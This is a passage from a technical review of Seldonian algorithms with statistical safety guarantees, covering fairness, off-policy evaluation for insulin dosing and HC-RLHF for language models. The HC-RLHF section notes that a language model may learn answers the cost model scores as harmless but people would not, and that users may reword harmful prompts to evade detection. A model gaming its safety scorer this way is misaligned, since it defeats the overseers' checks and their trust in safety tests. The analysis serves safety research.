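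Buchner, Schutte and colleagues independently reran Shifty's experiments in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2023), using the original code with small adjustments. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They used the same two data sets as the original, so their results don't show how Shifty performs on other data. They also found the code hard to follow, and some of its settings differed from those in the original paper.

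*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) takes a different approach, defining a program as fair if its predictions stay stable when the make-up of the groups changes. Its guarantees also cover a range of proportions, so the user doesn't need to know the final mix.

### Data for other people's models

Each of these algorithms tests a single program for a single task. An organization that supplies data to others doesn't know what they will build with it. It often supplies a representation, a set of numbers that summarizes each person, instead of the raw records. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) wanted to guarantee demographic parity for every program trained on such a representation. A gift from BERI helped pay for the work, and Hoag, a developer of the Seldonian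 Toolkit, listed BERI as an affiliation.

Their method, FRG, limits how much the representation reveals about a person's gender or ethnicity, as measured by mutual information. If the representation reveals almost nothing about gender, no program can use it to treat men and women very differently. But the formula that converts a limit on mutual information into a limit on the gap in treatment is very conservative. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on a set of census records, FRG had to keep its estimate of the mutual information below 0.0044. It did, but the actual gap was close to zero and the predictions were relatively poor. For a stricter target of 8 points, the researchers raised the limit to 0.32, about 70 times higher. This gave up the formal guarantee, but the gap stayed within the target in at least 90% of trials.

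In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced this limit with an adversary, a second program that tries to guess each person's gender from the representation. If the best possible adversary guesses "woman" for 55% of women and 45% of men, no yes/no program trained on the same representation can have a gap of more than 10 points. So the safety test only has to bound the adversary's gap.

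With δ = 0.1, the new version kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of trials on three data sets, and returned a solution in at least 90%. Each of six rival methods either broke the limit more often or predicted less well. But each setting had only 20 trials, and an algorithm with no failures in 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also requires the best possible adversary, but the researchers could only train a good one. If a customer later builds a better adversary, its gap could exceed the limit even though the representation passed the test.

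## Safety guarantees for decisions: insulin dosing and language models

A hospital can test a program that predicts length of stay by comparing its predictions with past patients' actual stays, but it can't test a new rule for dosing insulin this way because its records show only what followed the old doses. Trying the rule on patients would show how well it works but might harm them. Off-policy evaluation instead uses the old records to estimate how the new rule, or policy, would perform. RobinHood and ELF do this for a single decision per person. Treatment is a sequence of decisions, which makes the estimates much less certain.

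### Ten doses in a row

Importance sampling weights a sequence of decisions by multiplying the weights of the individual decisions. Suppose the old policy picks the higher of two doses half the time and the new one picks it 80% of the time. Each higher dose then has a weight of 1.6, as in the loan example, and a run of ten higher doses has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. Such a run happens about once in 1,000 times under the old policy and 107 times in 1,000 under the new one. The weight corrects for this difference, so the estimate is right on average.

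Any single estimate can still be far off. A thousand recorded runs will contain about one run of ten higher doses, and could easily contain none or two, yet that one run has to stand for 11% of what the new policy would do. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a weighted return can be anywhere from 0 to 110, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for that whole range. With δ = 0.05, its margin is

110 × √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)) ≈ 4.3.

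The true value is between 0 and 1, so a lower bound 4.3 below the estimate is useless. Cutting the margin to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million runs of ten doses each, or about 22 billion runs of twenty doses each.

### Bounds that ignore the largest possible weight

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found a bound that doesn't depend on this range. They worked on it at Adobe Research, where policies chose which advertisements to show and a bad policy would cost money. They cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. If c is too low, the cap removes much of the return, and if it is too high, the wide range loosens the bound. They use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, for the same reason that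 a safety test needs held-out data.

They compared this bound with three older ones using 100,000 runs of a simplified mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each run lasted up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest they observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

| Bound | What it depends on | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
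|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and observed spread | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein (new) | Chosen cap and observed spread | 0.154 |

Only Anderson's bound and the new bound are useful, and Anderson's requires all the data to come from a single old policy. The new bound also works with records from several policies, which a company or hospital will have if it has changed its methods over the years.

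Capping is safe only for lower bounds. If the returns measured harm, capping them would understate the harm. A user who wants to limit harm can instead measure its absence, for example by scoring each run 1 if no harm occurred and 0 if it did.

These arguments have many steps, and a mistake in one of them could invalidate the guarantee. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote part of the theory in HOL4, software that checks every step of a proof. They proved that importance sampling is right on average and that Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid confidence interval for a new policy's expected return. Earlier proofs by hand covered either separate options or a continuous range, but not a mixture of the two. Mixtures are common in practice. For example, if a calculator varies a dose at random but caps the change at a fixed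 amount, the dose can take any value between the limits and also has a real chance of landing exactly on either one.

The proof covers only the mathematics. Yeager and colleagues left for future work a proof that a program carries out the method correctly. Their interval also uses Hoeffding's inequality, the bound that was useless for ten doses, whereas the main medical experiment used the approximate t-test.

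### The insulin experiment

For the 2019 *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved as a substitute for animal trials. The policy was a bolus calculator, which tells a patient how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR.

A doctor has to tune CF and CR for each patient. The dose is the blood sugar reading minus the target, divided by CF, plus the grams of carbohydrate in the meal divided by CR. The target was 108 mg/dL, so a patient with a reading of 138, a 60-gram carbohydrate meal, a CF of 12 and a CR of 10 would need 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9.6 units. For the main simulated patient, a CR near 10 worked well, while 8.5 caused frequent hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to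 coma and death.

The experiment assumed that a doctor had set a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, which included both good and dangerous settings. Each day the simulator drew a pair of settings at random from this range and gave the patient three meals of random size at random times. The algorithm then had to choose among 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter the size of the original, and future settings would come from the one it chose.

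This design avoids most of the problems with long sequences because the only random choice is one pair of settings per day, so there are no weights to multiply. To evaluate one of the smaller ranges, the algorithm in effect averages the results from the days when the settings fell inside it, about a quarter of the record. The researchers further reduced chance variation by using predictions from a second simulated patient who responded similarly to insulin.

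The behavioral constraint was that low blood sugar must not be more prevalent under the new range than under the old one, with δ = 0.05. Prevalence was the average over the day of the squared shortfall below 108 mg/dL, so a shortfall of 40 counted four times as much as one of 20. The return penalized high readings too, but half as heavily. Because there were only 27 options, the algorithm tested each one on all the data instead of splitting it. It used a much smaller δ for each test so that the total risk stayed at 5%, then chose the option with the best estimated return among those that passed.

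The standard method in the comparison was the same algorithm without the constraint, and it picked the range with the highest estimated return. Thomas and colleagues ran both methods 200 times at each of many data sizes, from 5 days to a year. With little data, the standard method often made low blood sugar more common, even though its return already penalized low readings. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, and always did with about five months.

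The advantage was largely confined to the first two or three months. With about 75 days of data, the standard method was safe at least 95% of the time, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions often at roughly the same point. The guarantee therefore added little waiting time. A user who knew that 75 days was enough could have used the standard method, but in practice nobody would know that beforehand.

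The improvement in low blood sugar came with more time at high blood sugar, which the constraint didn't limit. When the researchers changed the constraint to forbid an increase in high blood sugar, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 options, and each one either broke this constraint or lowered the return, so NSF was correct. They repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials for each constraint, and the failure rate stayed well below 5%.

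All the patients were simulated, and the calculator was simpler than a modern one. It ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation left out exercise. To provide the data, a real patient would also have to spend weeks on randomly varied settings, some of them dangerous. Thomas and colleagues said that neither algorithm was meant for direct clinical use. Insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically were already in use, but they relied on conventional control methods. In 2022 Yeager and colleagues, including Thomas, wrote that proposed uses of reinforcement learning in insulin dosing, sepsis, epilepsy and autonomous vehicles had not been realized, partly because of safety concerns.

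### Working with unfamiliar partners

Many problems can't be reduced to one random choice per run. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the universities of Verona and Crete, addresses longer sequences of choices. One example is a warehouse robot that has to work alongside robots from other makers, some cautious and some reckless, without any agreed way of coordinating. The user supplies old records, a list of candidate policies and a list of the ways the partners might behave. The algorithm infers the kind of partner from the records and returns the best candidate policy that passes the safety test.

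To reduce the amount of data needed, it uses a doubly robust estimate. A model predicts each run's return, and the importance weight applies only to the error in that prediction. In a simplified example, a run has a weight of 110, a predicted return of 0.70 and an actual return of 0.75. Ordinary importance sampling counts it as 110 × 0.75 = 82.5, while the doubly robust estimate counts it as 0.70 + 110 × 0.05 = 6.2. If the user knows the old policy's probabilities, the estimate is right on average even when the model is wrong, but a bad model makes it less precise.

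Zorzi and colleagues tested their method on three games. In the simplest, where three players must choose the same action to advance, a method that ignored the constraint picked an unacceptable policy 10% to 25% of the time, while theirs never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, their method needed at least 5,000 recorded games to return policies regularly. With fewer games, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy, but the version using the capped bound from 2015 did not. In the third game, where players must team up to collect food, the t-test version returned a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 games.

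Ordinary importance sampling, even in an improved form, returned no policy in the blackjack experiments, so the model of the partners was essential. But the model is also the main obstacle to applying the method to larger problems. It requires an exact calculation that becomes slow as the game grows, and the researchers' attempts to approximate it with neural networks failed. The method also assumes that the partners don't adapt to the new policy, though a human colleague almost certainly would.

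### HC-RLHF

A language model is easier to test than a dosing rule in one respect. The developer can have it answer thousands of prompts before any user sees a response, without having to estimate its behavior from another model's records. Judging that many answers is difficult, so Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a second model trained on people's judgments. ALL developed their method, HC-RLHF, with another Amherst laboratory that works on safe robotics.

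HC-RLHF builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on a reward learned from people's preferences. RLHF typically uses one reward for both helpfulness and safety. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, separates the two, and HC-RLHF adds a statistical guarantee. It has three stages.

First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The researchers train two models on these comparisons: a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. The gap between two responses' scores from the same model gives the predicted probability that a person would rank them the same way. For example, a cost gap of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that a person would call the higher-scoring response more harmful.

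The second stage is candidate selection. The algorithm trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point, subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the user's limit on harm and K sets how cautious the constraint is. Safe RLHF limits only the average. In both methods the algorithm adjusts the weight on the penalty during training, so the user doesn't have to guess λ.

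K has one part that shrinks as the training batches get larger and another that shrinks as the safety test gets larger. For example, with batches of 64 prompts, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the researchers' formula gives a K of about 0.69. The safety test would require a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that met the training constraint would pass easily.

Finally, the candidate model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the safety test applies a t-test to the average cost. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF), the developer can go back to the original model.

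Chittepu and colleagues applied this to three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they trained the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. No failures in 30 independent trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence, just under the 10% limit set by δ. But because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment doesn't show whether it would catch an unsafe one.

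A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on the Llama model at five limits, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced a safe model at limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at the two strictest, −9 and −12. The researchers ran the experiment once and say that a single trial can't establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

GPT-4 also compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the count was 46 to 29. On a separate set of prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, HC-RLHF won 28% of comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest. The helpfulness result is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for harmlessness, which is what the guarantee covers.

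### What the bound on harm covers

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, which can differ from actual harm. During training, the language model may learn to produce answers that the cost model rates as harmless but a person would not. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this, because the same cost model scores the answers in both training and the safety test. A stronger check would have people, or a separately trained model, score the answers in the safety test.

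The meaning of a zero score is also uncertain. The cost model learns only from comparisons between responses, and adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF added training terms that pushed the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, and the comparisons alone don't make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

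Here too, a model with an acceptable average can still cause rare disasters. Suppose 1% of prompts come from people seeking dangerous help, and the answers to them have a cost of 20, while all other answers have a cost of −1. The average is −0.79, so the model is acceptable at τ = 0. In the researchers' results, 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses were above the harm threshold. A developer could limit the share of harmful responses instead of the average cost. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.7 percentage points, so a model with 3% harmful responses could pass a limit of 5%.

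If the dangerous prompts in this example rose from 1% to 10%, the average cost would be 1.1 and the model would no longer be acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes prompts stay the same after release, but that harmful ones may become more common and users may reword them to avoid detection. I expect this assumption to fail quickly for a public chatbot.

 

### Regulating a policy that someone else trained

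HC-RLHF has to train the model itself, and if the result fails the safety test, the developer gets no new model. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a method that can regulate a policy without access to the process that trained it. The user needs a policy already known to be safe, records of that policy's behavior, and an optimized policy from any source. The method limits how far the optimized policy may depart from the safe one.

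The method caps the same ratio that importance sampling uses as a weight. Suppose the safe policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the optimized policy gives it 20% of the time, a ratio of 20. With a cap of 5, the combined policy may give that answer at most about 5% of the time. The system draws answers from one of the policies and randomly rejects some of them to get the right proportions. A low cap keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a high cap lets it act almost like the optimized one. Unlike the 2015 bound, which caps weighted returns only in the calculation, this method changes what the policy does.

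The algorithm uses the safe policy's records to determine how high the cap can go. It starts from cautious values and raises the cap as long as the estimated loss, with an allowance for uncertainty, stays within the user's limit. The researchers tested the method on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule tests, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that couldn't be made.

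A Seldonian algorithm limits the chance that the data lead to an unacceptable policy, while the conformal method limits the expected loss, averaged over both the possible data sets and the policy's actions. For example, the limit on harm might be 10%. If a method produces a policy with 5% harm from 90% of data sets and one with 50% harm from the other 10%, its average harm is 9.5%, which meets the conformal limit. But it fails a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05, because 10% of data sets lead to an unacceptable policy. A method that causes 10% harm with 95% of data sets and 100% harm with the rest meets the Seldonian constraint, but its average harm of 14.5% exceeds the conformal limit.

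The Seldonian guarantee better suits a hospital that will choose one policy and keep it for years, since a low average risk over data sets it never collected doesn't help if its own policy harms half its patients. But the Seldonian approach needs enough data for a confident bound and may return "No Solution Found" (NSF). The conformal method can fall back towards the safe policy instead, and the user can change the risk limit without retraining. However, it takes extra computation each time the system rejects an answer, and it requires a safe policy to start from.
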